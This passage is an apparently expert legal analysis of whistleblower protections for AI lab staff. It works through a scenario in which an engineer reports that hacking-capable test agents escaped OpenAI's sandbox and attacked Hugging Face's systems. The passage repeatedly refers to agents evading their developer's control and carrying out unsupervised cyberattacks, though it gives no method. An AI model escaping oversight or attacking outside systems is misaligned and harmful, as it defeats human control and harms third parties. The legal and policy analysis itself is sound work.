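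She would also have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Federal employees have had protection for such reports since 1978, and their cases give some guidance. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A judge could learn little about any of these from an email that says "the sandbox isn't safe". The engineer would do better to write that agents built to hack, with their safeguards reduced, have already reached the internet, that they could break into an outside company's systems, and that this could happen as soon as the tests restart.

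Even then, OpenAI could argue that stolen code does not endanger health or safety. That may well be true of Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, but the argument would be weaker if the agents could reach a hospital or a power company.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 20 November 2026 has complicated reports to Congress. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the agency considers privileged. National Law Review explains that the order does not mention employees and cannot override the statutes. But the statutes excuse an employer that punishes someone on an official's mandatory instruction, if the instruction is within the official's legal authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under the executive order could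 qualify.

### The 2026 contractor bill

Congress has spent much of 2026 on the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would remove that excuse. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

The Senate passed a bill to expand whistleblower protections for federal contractors, S. 874, on 29 April, and the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Both would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep whistleblower claims out of court, and would protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. They would also cover individual contractors and make clear that former employees can bring claims. The present statutes exclude intelligence work. The Senate text in the April Congressional Record (2026) deletes that exclusion, while the House text in the July Congressional Record (2026) keeps it. The two chambers still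 had to settle their differences, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains, so its headline is slightly misleading.

A third version, S. 4631, reached the House floor on 30 November. The chair ruled that it had passed by voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Republican who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Members commonly object this way to get a recorded vote, so it is not a sign that Grothman had turned against the bill. The House schedule listed the bill "as amended", according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), so the Senate would have to agree to the changes. The bill lapses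 if it is unfinished when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

The bill would add little protection for reports of danger, which the statutes already cover. The April and July versions put danger in a separate clause that doesn't mention a contract, which should make it harder for an employer to argue that the danger must arise from government work. But in the July debate the bill's manager, Eric Burlison, described the protected dangers as ones "related to a contract or grant", and an employer could quote him to support that argument.

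### California and New York

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers private employers generally, so its coverage of OpenAI does not depend on the company's contracts or listing plans. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. She can tell a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also protects her if the company punishes her because it wrongly thinks she has gone to an agency, or fears she will.

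The engineer's manager may already have known what she told him, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about a bar worker with unpaid wages, that a report can be a disclosure even if the recipient already knows the facts. Her email therefore meets the requirements for employer and recipient. It is weak on the requirement for subject matter, because she has not found a law that the test environment breaks. She did not have to cite one in the email, but in court she would need to point to a statute or rule that she could reasonably have thought OpenAI was violating.

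California also lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. The policy must be fundamental, well established when the employee is dismissed, and rooted in a constitution, a statute or a regulation that puts a statute into effect. Richard Green, who inspected aircraft parts at Ralee Engineering, lost his job after objecting that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. In 1998 California's Supreme Court let his claim go ahead, because the public policy in favour of safe aircraft was rooted in federal aviation rules. He needed only a reasonable suspicion that the company was breaking those rules.

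An AI engineer resembles Green in most respects, but she has no equivalent of the aviation rules to rely on. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise some form of public-policy exception to at-will employment, and that it should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact. He may be right in some states, but in California she would still have to find a legal source for the policy, and the claim covers dismissal but not a lost bonus or a worse assignment.

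New York's law is the most helpful of these to someone whose employer has broken no rule. Since January 2022, Labor Law section 740 has protected an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is violating a law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors, which is useful because AI laboratories hire outside testers. An employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

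New York's law probably does not cover the engineer, because she works in San Francisco. If she worked in OpenAI's New York office, she could base her case on the danger alone, but the phrase "health or safety" would again be her main difficulty. New York's highest court held in 1990 that fraudulent billing was not a danger to health or safety, and a judge might treat a data theft the same way.

### The laws compared

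| Law | Subject of the report | Employer | Who may receive it | Time to bring a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Listed frauds, SEC rules, shareholder fraud | Companies with registered securities, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Supervisor, internal investigator, federal agency, Congress | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Securities violations | Any, listed or not | The SEC, before the retaliation | Usually six years |
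| False Claims Act | Fraud on the government | Any | Internal complaints count, as do steps towards a lawsuit | Three years |
| 10 USC 4701 and 41 USC 4712 | Breaches of law and serious misconduct related to contracts; substantial and specific danger | Federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees, outside intelligence work | Congress, inspector general, law enforcement, responsible staff at the company | Three years |
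| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Violation of any statute, rule or regulation | Any in California | Government agency, supervisor, colleague who can investigate or correct | Three years in court; one year at the Labor Commissioner |
| California public-policy claim | Conduct against a fundamental policy found in law | Any in California; dismissal only | No fixed list; internal reports can count | Two years |
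| New York Labor Law 740 | Violation of law; substantial and specific danger | Any in New York | Supervisor or public body | Two years |

The time limits run from the retaliation, not the report. If OpenAI fired the engineer on 31 July 2026, she would have until 31 July 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. If Sarbanes-Oxley covered her, she would have to complain to the Department of Labor by 27 January 2027. Somers missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, which left him relying on Dodd-Frank.

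### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee whose report qualifies must also show that her employer penalised her because of it. Companies rarely put that reason in writing. They are more likely to cite a reorganisation or poor performance, which is sometimes the real reason.

Sarbanes-Oxley, the two contractor statutes and section 1102.5 all use a two-step test. The employee first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if other reasons played a larger one. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This higher standard requires, roughly, that the claim be highly probable.

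Circumstantial evidence can be enough for the first step. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2009 stimulus law gives two examples: the official who took the action knew about the report, or the action followed soon enough for a reasonable person to see a connection. The contractor statutes use a similar test, taken from the law on federal employees. Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation if the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the report, but the employer can rebut that presumption.

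In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the manager bore any ill will. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant it, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not shown that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent", a requirement the Supreme Court rejected.

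UBS fired Murray in 2012, and his case was still unresolved in February 2025. That month the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury, and ordered a new trial.

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) is the equivalent case under California law. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG and said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to unpopular shades so that PPG would not have to buy it back from the retailer. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. The federal trial court ruled against him because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. California's Supreme Court held that he only had to show that his complaints contributed to the firing, even if his poor sales did too. PPG would then need clear and convincing evidence that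 it would have fired him anyway.

Suppose OpenAI dismissed the engineer on 31 July in a small round of job cuts, the person who chose the names had read her email, and her last review was good. These facts would probably satisfy the first step, provided the email was a protected disclosure. OpenAI would have a strong defence if it could produce a list of planned job cuts from May with her name on it. A memo about her weaknesses that her manager wrote in mid-July would be much less convincing. She should therefore keep a record of when she reported, to whom, and what her reviews said before then, without taking confidential files home.

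Some of the other laws require employees to prove a stronger link between the report and the employer's response. Under the False Claims Act, most federal appeals courts require proof that the company would not have acted against the employee without the report. In a California public-policy claim, the report must have been a substantial reason for the dismissal.

### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's main problem is the subject of her report. Five of the seven rows in the table cover only reports with some connection to a breach of law or a legally established policy. Only the contractor statutes and New York's law protect a report of a danger that involves no such breach. Bommasani and colleagues note that when a government buys AI from a private company, public-sector protections may extend to that company's staff.

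Reporting illegal conduct does not guarantee protection either. A 2022 federal law requires companies to report certain cyber incidents, but Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, pointed out to TechTarget that it has no whistleblower section for employees who want it enforced. Section 1102.5 could still protect a California employee because it covers breaches of federal law, but an employee in a state with weaker rules might have no protection.

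There are reasonable arguments for limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct. Employers can find out in advance what the law forbids. Judges are better at deciding whether a rule exists than whether a sandbox is secure. Researchers at a lab also often disagree about risk, and if every such disagreement were a protected disclosure, a manager might struggle to dismiss anyone whose view had been rejected.

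But the limit works poorly for a technology that is changing faster than the rules about it, because people will often notice a new danger before any law forbids it. The "substantial and specific" standard already excludes vague unease and ordinary disagreements about research, which meets much of the employers' objection. The standard also already applies to staff at AI companies that hold certain federal contracts, so it would be odd to call it unworkable for AI companies.

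When an employee reports a danger, a lawyer will usually look for a legal violation connected to it. The company's public statements are often the most promising place to look, because it may be unlawful to tell customers or investors that a safeguard is strong even if using a weak one is lawful. SB 53 also makes some false or broken safety promises unlawful. Computer crime law may also apply if AI agents have entered someone else's systems, but those offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and it is unsettled how that applies to a company whose agents escaped.

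### What California's suit against OpenAI adds

Bonta makes such an argument on behalf of the state in his suit of 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the suit has two claims. The first is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and allowed its agents into other organisations' systems, and so broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

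Both claims rest on state statutes, and maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California. An employee who reasonably believed that a test was grounds for either claim could therefore argue that she was reporting a violation of law under section 1102.5. An employer could not easily call that belief absurd, since the state's Attorney General has gone to court over it.

The claim about misleading statements is probably more useful to employees. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this claim, a breach of an internal safety policy can become part of an illegal practice when the company has told the public it has such safeguards. That would considerably narrow the illegality gap for employees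 of labs that publish detailed safety commitments, but would help employees less at labs that make no such commitments.

The nuisance claim is harder to use before anything has gone wrong. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, but an engineer with one set of logs would struggle to compare the two. On 5 July she knew of no outside victim. "Unfair" is also a loose term, and California's appeals courts have defined it in several ways. An employer would say that if every risky practice counts as unfair, the requirement that a practice be illegal means nothing. A judge might well agree and want something more definite.

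The suit has other limits as evidence. If the court dismisses one of the claims, a belief based on that claim becomes harder to defend. The suit also came more than four months after the engineer's email. A court would ask whether her belief was reasonable on the facts she had when she reported, so she cannot claim to have relied on the later complaint. She could at most cite it to show that a competent lawyer, looking at similar facts, also saw a violation.

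It is more useful to someone who reports now. An employee at OpenAI, or at another lab in California, could send an email that quotes a public statement about how the company contains its tests, describes what is in the logs, and says she believes the difference makes the statement misleading under the Unfair Competition Law. The engineer could also send such an email if the problem has continued, because a new report gets its own protection and she could now name a law.

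Outside California, the suit adds little protection. It does not make a dangerous test securities fraud or a breach of a federal contract, and New York's law already protects reports of danger.

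## Whistleblower rules in AI laws: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Several frontier AI laws now include their own whistleblower rules. California's SB 53 has the most detailed ones, which protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Illinois and Connecticut copied much of SB 53, while New York dropped the employee protections from its bill before passing it. The European Union instead extended its general whistleblower law to cover breaches of its AI Act.

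### What an employee can report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those reports. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

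The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the threshold is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

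- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Employees can also report violations of SB 53's own rules on safety and transparency. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework violates the law. An employee who notices that her team has skipped a promised test can report this without showing that anyone is in danger. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also violations, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

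This could help the engineer, who could not name a law that OpenAI had broken. If OpenAI promised in its framework to run hacking tests in isolation, she could argue that her email of 4 July reported a violation of SB 53. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, and a promise about ordinary security on another web page would not count.

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects companies' incident reports and accepts reports from the public. An employee who reports to the office would have to rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers government agencies generally but only protects reports of illegal conduct.

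### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, they must update the person who reported on the investigation and on what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. If OpenAI had followed these rules after an anonymous report in late May about the agents' internet access, its directors would have learned of it by the end of August. The attack was in July, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late.

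An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee with a sincere but far-fetched worry can therefore use the channel, but if the company identifies her and retaliates, she could lose her case.

Courts apply the same two-step test under SB 53 as under section 1102.5. If the employee wins, the court can make the developer pay her lawyers. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case is pending, which might keep her in her job. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be valuable because these cases can take many years. Trevor Murray's case against UBS was still unresolved 13 years after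 he lost his job.

SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident, but an employee who loses her job has to bring her own case.

### Who and what SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities. It probably excludes a product manager who sees that a launch date has left no time for a test, and perhaps a researcher who trains a model but does not assess it. The law doesn't mention contractors, so outside testers seem to have no protection under it, although labs hire them to find dangers.

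The engineer is a borderline case. She could argue that she addresses the risk of losing control of a model, because the security of a test environment depends partly on the people who run its infrastructure. OpenAI could answer that this is the security team's responsibility and that she only keeps the machines running.

Under SB 53, an employee's job description matters only if she reports a danger that breaks no law. The act protects only some employees who report such dangers, but it expressly preserves the right of the others to report violations of it under section 1102.5. An accountant can therefore report that the company has broken its safety framework, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a catastrophic danger that the framework does not mention.

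The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many serious dangers. The examples below are invented.

| Danger | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could break into a power company by themselves and cause hundreds of deaths | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material | An unsupervised cyberattack above the threshold |
| Agents could shut down a hospital's computers, with about 20 deaths | No | Too few deaths, unless many more people are seriously injured |
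| A chatbot encourages suicide, and 200 users die over a year | No | The deaths do not come from a single incident |
| Criminals closely direct a model in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not | Humans supervise the attack, and the model evades nobody's control |
| A model secretly manipulates voters in an election | No | No deaths, injuries or property damage |

No one has reported that the attack on Hugging Face did anywhere near $1 billion of damage. But an employee can report a risk before it causes harm, and the agents met the other conditions by evading OpenAI's control and carrying out a cyberattack. The engineer would have to argue that agents with those abilities could foreseeably have caused a far larger disaster. The act does not define "material", so it is unclear whether, say, a 1% chance of such a disaster would be enough.

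A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. Otherwise, an embarrassing product failure that cut a large company's market value by a few percent might qualify as a catastrophe.

### What SB 53 took from SB 1047 and the state's policy report

According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California's legislature passed SB 53 a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill whose requirements critics called heavy-handed. SB 1047 already contained SB 53's anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and its ban on contracts that prevent reporting.

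Its protections were wider than those in SB 53, covering employees in any job as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used a similar definition of "employee", so other legislators evidently thought it workable.

After the veto, Newsom asked for the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of more than illegal acts, such as breaches of a company's own safety policy, and pointed to good-faith reporting in fields such as cybersecurity. They also asked whether to cover contractors and noted that wider coverage could make companies more accountable. SB 53 largely follows the suggestion about safety policies, since it makes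 a company's published framework binding, but it does not cover contractors.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless welcomes the internal channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights. A developer must either display a notice at work and give an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. A lab that takes the second option has to decide which employees are covered, so someone who is unsure whether she is covered could start by checking whether she has received a notice.

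### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has no employee protections. Legislators removed them from the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

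The act may still help whistleblowers indirectly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaching one will violate state law. New York's Labor Law 740 already protects people who report violations of law, whatever their job. From January, someone at a lab's New York office should therefore be able to report a broken safety promise without also proving a danger to public health or safety.

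Illinois's SB 315 protects employees who report risks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk are nearly identical to those in California's SB 53, and it adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients for employees' reports. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an improvement on California's law.

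The AI-specific part of SB 315 is weaker than California's law. It lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders, and it gives individuals no right to sue. Employees will do better under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends and which lets them sue. The amended act, printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee can report the conduct to a supervisor or a government agency. The act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the employee to work on risk.

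SB 315 adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that protects good-faith disclosures of any violation of the new AI law. The clause does not specify a recipient, so an employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper. No court has considered that argument, and a judge might assume that the legislature meant the same recipients as in the rest of the act. The clause will cover fewer possible violations in its first year, because large developers do not have to publish and follow a framework under Illinois law until 2028.

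Connecticut's governor signed an AI law, SB 5, in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*, 2026). The law's whistleblower rules have applied since 1 October. They use California's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds for catastrophic risk but don't list a model's escape from control as a separate kind of catastrophic risk (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

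The provision forbids a developer to have a policy or contract that allows retaliation against a covered employee but, oddly, does not directly forbid the retaliation itself. A company could argue that retaliation by a single manager is not a policy. Only the state can enforce the rules, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

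### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It already protected some reports about AI because they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

The Directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants, trainees and former staff, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Directive applies only where EU law governs the working relationship, so an employee in San Francisco with an American contract is not covered.

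The report must concern a breach of EU law or an attempt to get round it, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Reports about AI safety can meet this test because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. The AI Act already makes security a legal duty, whereas in California she might have to find a promise of it in the company's framework.

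It is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about models that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an unreleased model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. The Directive also depends on national laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act to theirs. A directive binds governments rather than private employers, so an employee in a country that is late may struggle to use it against a lab.

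Protected people can report inside the company, to a public authority, or both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employer that punishes someone after they report must prove that the report was not the reason. A report may include trade secrets if they are necessary to reveal the breach.

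The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025, it launched its own reporting tool for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool accepts reports about general-purpose models and about the AI systems that the Office supervises directly (Latvijas Banka, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*).

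Whistleblowers can write reports in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them further questions without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office is supposed to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to the legal journal eucrim. The Office also runs two complaint channels, but both require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

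The engineer could probably use the tool, because she works for a provider of general-purpose models. But the Directive would not protect her job, and section 1102.5 covers violations of American law. She would have to rely mostly on staying anonymous, which would be difficult if she repeated what she had already written to her manager under her own name.

The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press or the public, which SB 53 does not. Under Article 15, a whistleblower can go public if she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. Other grounds are a risk of retaliation for reporting to the authority, or good reason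 to think the authority would not deal with the breach properly, for instance because it is colluding with the company.

Suppose a colleague in Dublin found the same kind of logs today and learned that the tests would restart in three days. She would have a reasonable argument for going public, since waiting three months for an answer would be pointless. But countries have implemented this part of the Directive differently, and going public without legal advice would be a large risk.

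### Staff in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where neither the Directive nor SB 53 is likely to protect its staff. They rely mainly on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to cover whistleblowers.

The rules protect a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A DeepMind researcher could therefore report that a model is likely to injure a single user. The rules also cover agency workers and some contractors, and they void any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

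An employee can report to her employer, to a lawyer, or to a regulator on an official list. She can go to a regulator only if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that regulator's remit. She might find it hard to identify the right regulator for a loss of control over an AI agent. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. In most cases, she must either have already raised the matter or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances.

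Unfair dismissal is harder to prove under British law than retaliation is under California law. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it, whereas in California the disclosure only has to contribute. But British law sets no upper limit on compensation, which could be important to someone who loses valuable equity.

| Law | Who has protection | Danger that breaks no law | Who may receive the report | Start date |
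|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No | Nobody | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California; any employee who reports a violation of the act | Only from a catastrophic risk, but the general Whistleblower Act covers other dangers | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | 1 January 2027 |
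| Connecticut SB 5 | As in California | Only from a catastrophic risk | Not specified | 1 October 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | No | The company or an authority; the public under conditions | 2 August 2026 for the AI Act |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including some contractors | Yes | Employer, lawyer, listed regulator; others under conditions | 1999 for the whistleblower rules |

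### The case for a narrow threshold, and against it

Concern about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than who may make one. A lab could reasonably worry that wider protection would let more people disclose how it trained a dangerous model or where its security is weak. But SB 53 already restricts who may receive a report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing one to another part of government. Excluding most employees adds little protection for secrets, because the covered employees are the ones most likely to know the sensitive details.

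The more serious objection is that protecting speculative claims could turn ordinary disagreements about risk into protected disclosures. A high threshold gives managers some certainty and keeps courts out of those disagreements.

However, a high threshold does not exclude speculation very well. SB 53 covers claims that a future model could kill more than 50 people but not claims that a chatbot is giving ten users dangerous medical advice, even though the first kind is usually harder to check. The requirement that a danger be "specific" excludes vague fears better, and it would work just as well for smaller dangers.

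A narrow law is also easier to pass, which was a good reason to start with one after the veto of SB 1047 but is a weaker reason to keep the threshold. Illinois already protects employees who report any substantial and specific danger, and British employers have operated under a similar rule since 1999. California could adopt such a rule and still restrict who receives the reports. It could also cover contractors, who, like employees, may lose their work for reporting a danger.

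From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees. The summaries should give a first idea of how many people report under SB 53 and whether many of their claims are speculative, but they will not count people who kept quiet because they were not covered.

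## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for people who work on AI. The leading proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people anywhere in the country who report serious danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The main House bill on frontier AI safety, the FRONTIER Act, does not protect employees.

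### What an employee could report

Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". She would be protected even if she was wrong, as long as she reasonably believed that what she reported met the bill's definition of either.

An AI violation can be a breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, this includes a tax offence that a company commits while training a model. It does not include breaches of state law, so someone who reports only that her employer has broken SB 53 would still depend on California's protections.

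Grassley's bill also defines "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The federal contractor statutes use nearly the same standard, but the bill adds national security and does not require the employer to have a government contract.

The wording is flawed because it protects reports of a poor response to a danger rather than reports of the danger itself. An employee who tells her manager about a problem within an hour of finding it may not be protected, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly. A court would probably read the clause generously to avoid penalizing prompt reports, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

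An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. Suppose a researcher finds that former staff can still log in to the server holding her company's newest model. She could report this without showing that anyone had stolen the model, that a theft would endanger the public or that the company had responded badly. The definition does not cover older models. It also requires a "person" to acquire the technology, so it may not cover a model that escapes by itself.

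### Who would have protection, and whom they could tell

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a small start-up or a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as well as to OpenAI.

Someone with a concern could take it to:

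- the US Attorney General, or the appropriate regulatory official;
- any regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate the problem or do something about it.

An employee would also have protection if she testified or helped in an official investigation, but not if she went to a journalist, a campaign group or another company.

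The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. An employee who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence would therefore risk losing protection, even if her report was accurate.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation would first have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue her employer in federal court and request a jury trial.

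Under the bill, an employee would have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, because complaints follow the procedure in 49 USC 42121(b), a law for airline workers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit for a claim as six years, which could mislead someone who has just lost her job, because that limit applies only to the lawsuit. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI had fired the engineer on 31 July 2026, she would have had until 29 October to complain. If she had filed on the last day and received no decision, she could have sued from late April 2027.

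The bill's time limits for filing a lawsuit are confusing. It bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts. It also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which seems pointless if the six-year limit always applies. Someone who knows straight away why she was fired is safest assuming that she has three years.

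The same airline law sets the burden of proof, using the two-step test that Sarbanes-Oxley also uses. An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Unlike under Dodd-Frank, a report to a manager could be enough to qualify for protection.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not require an employee to go through arbitration or mediation before using them. She could therefore bring her case in open court, where other staff could learn about it.

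### The case for the bill

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) mainly argues that the law often falls far behind new technology. Its example is Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts had dealt with Napster, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle whether they were legal until 2005. If AI law develops as slowly, an employee could see a serious danger years before anyone knows whether it is illegal.

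Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose new model can, with some effort, be made to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Writing in June 2025, they doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. SB 53 has since improved her position in California, because it prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk. But if the company released the model without saying anything false, she would still have to show that the danger was large enough for SB 53 to apply.

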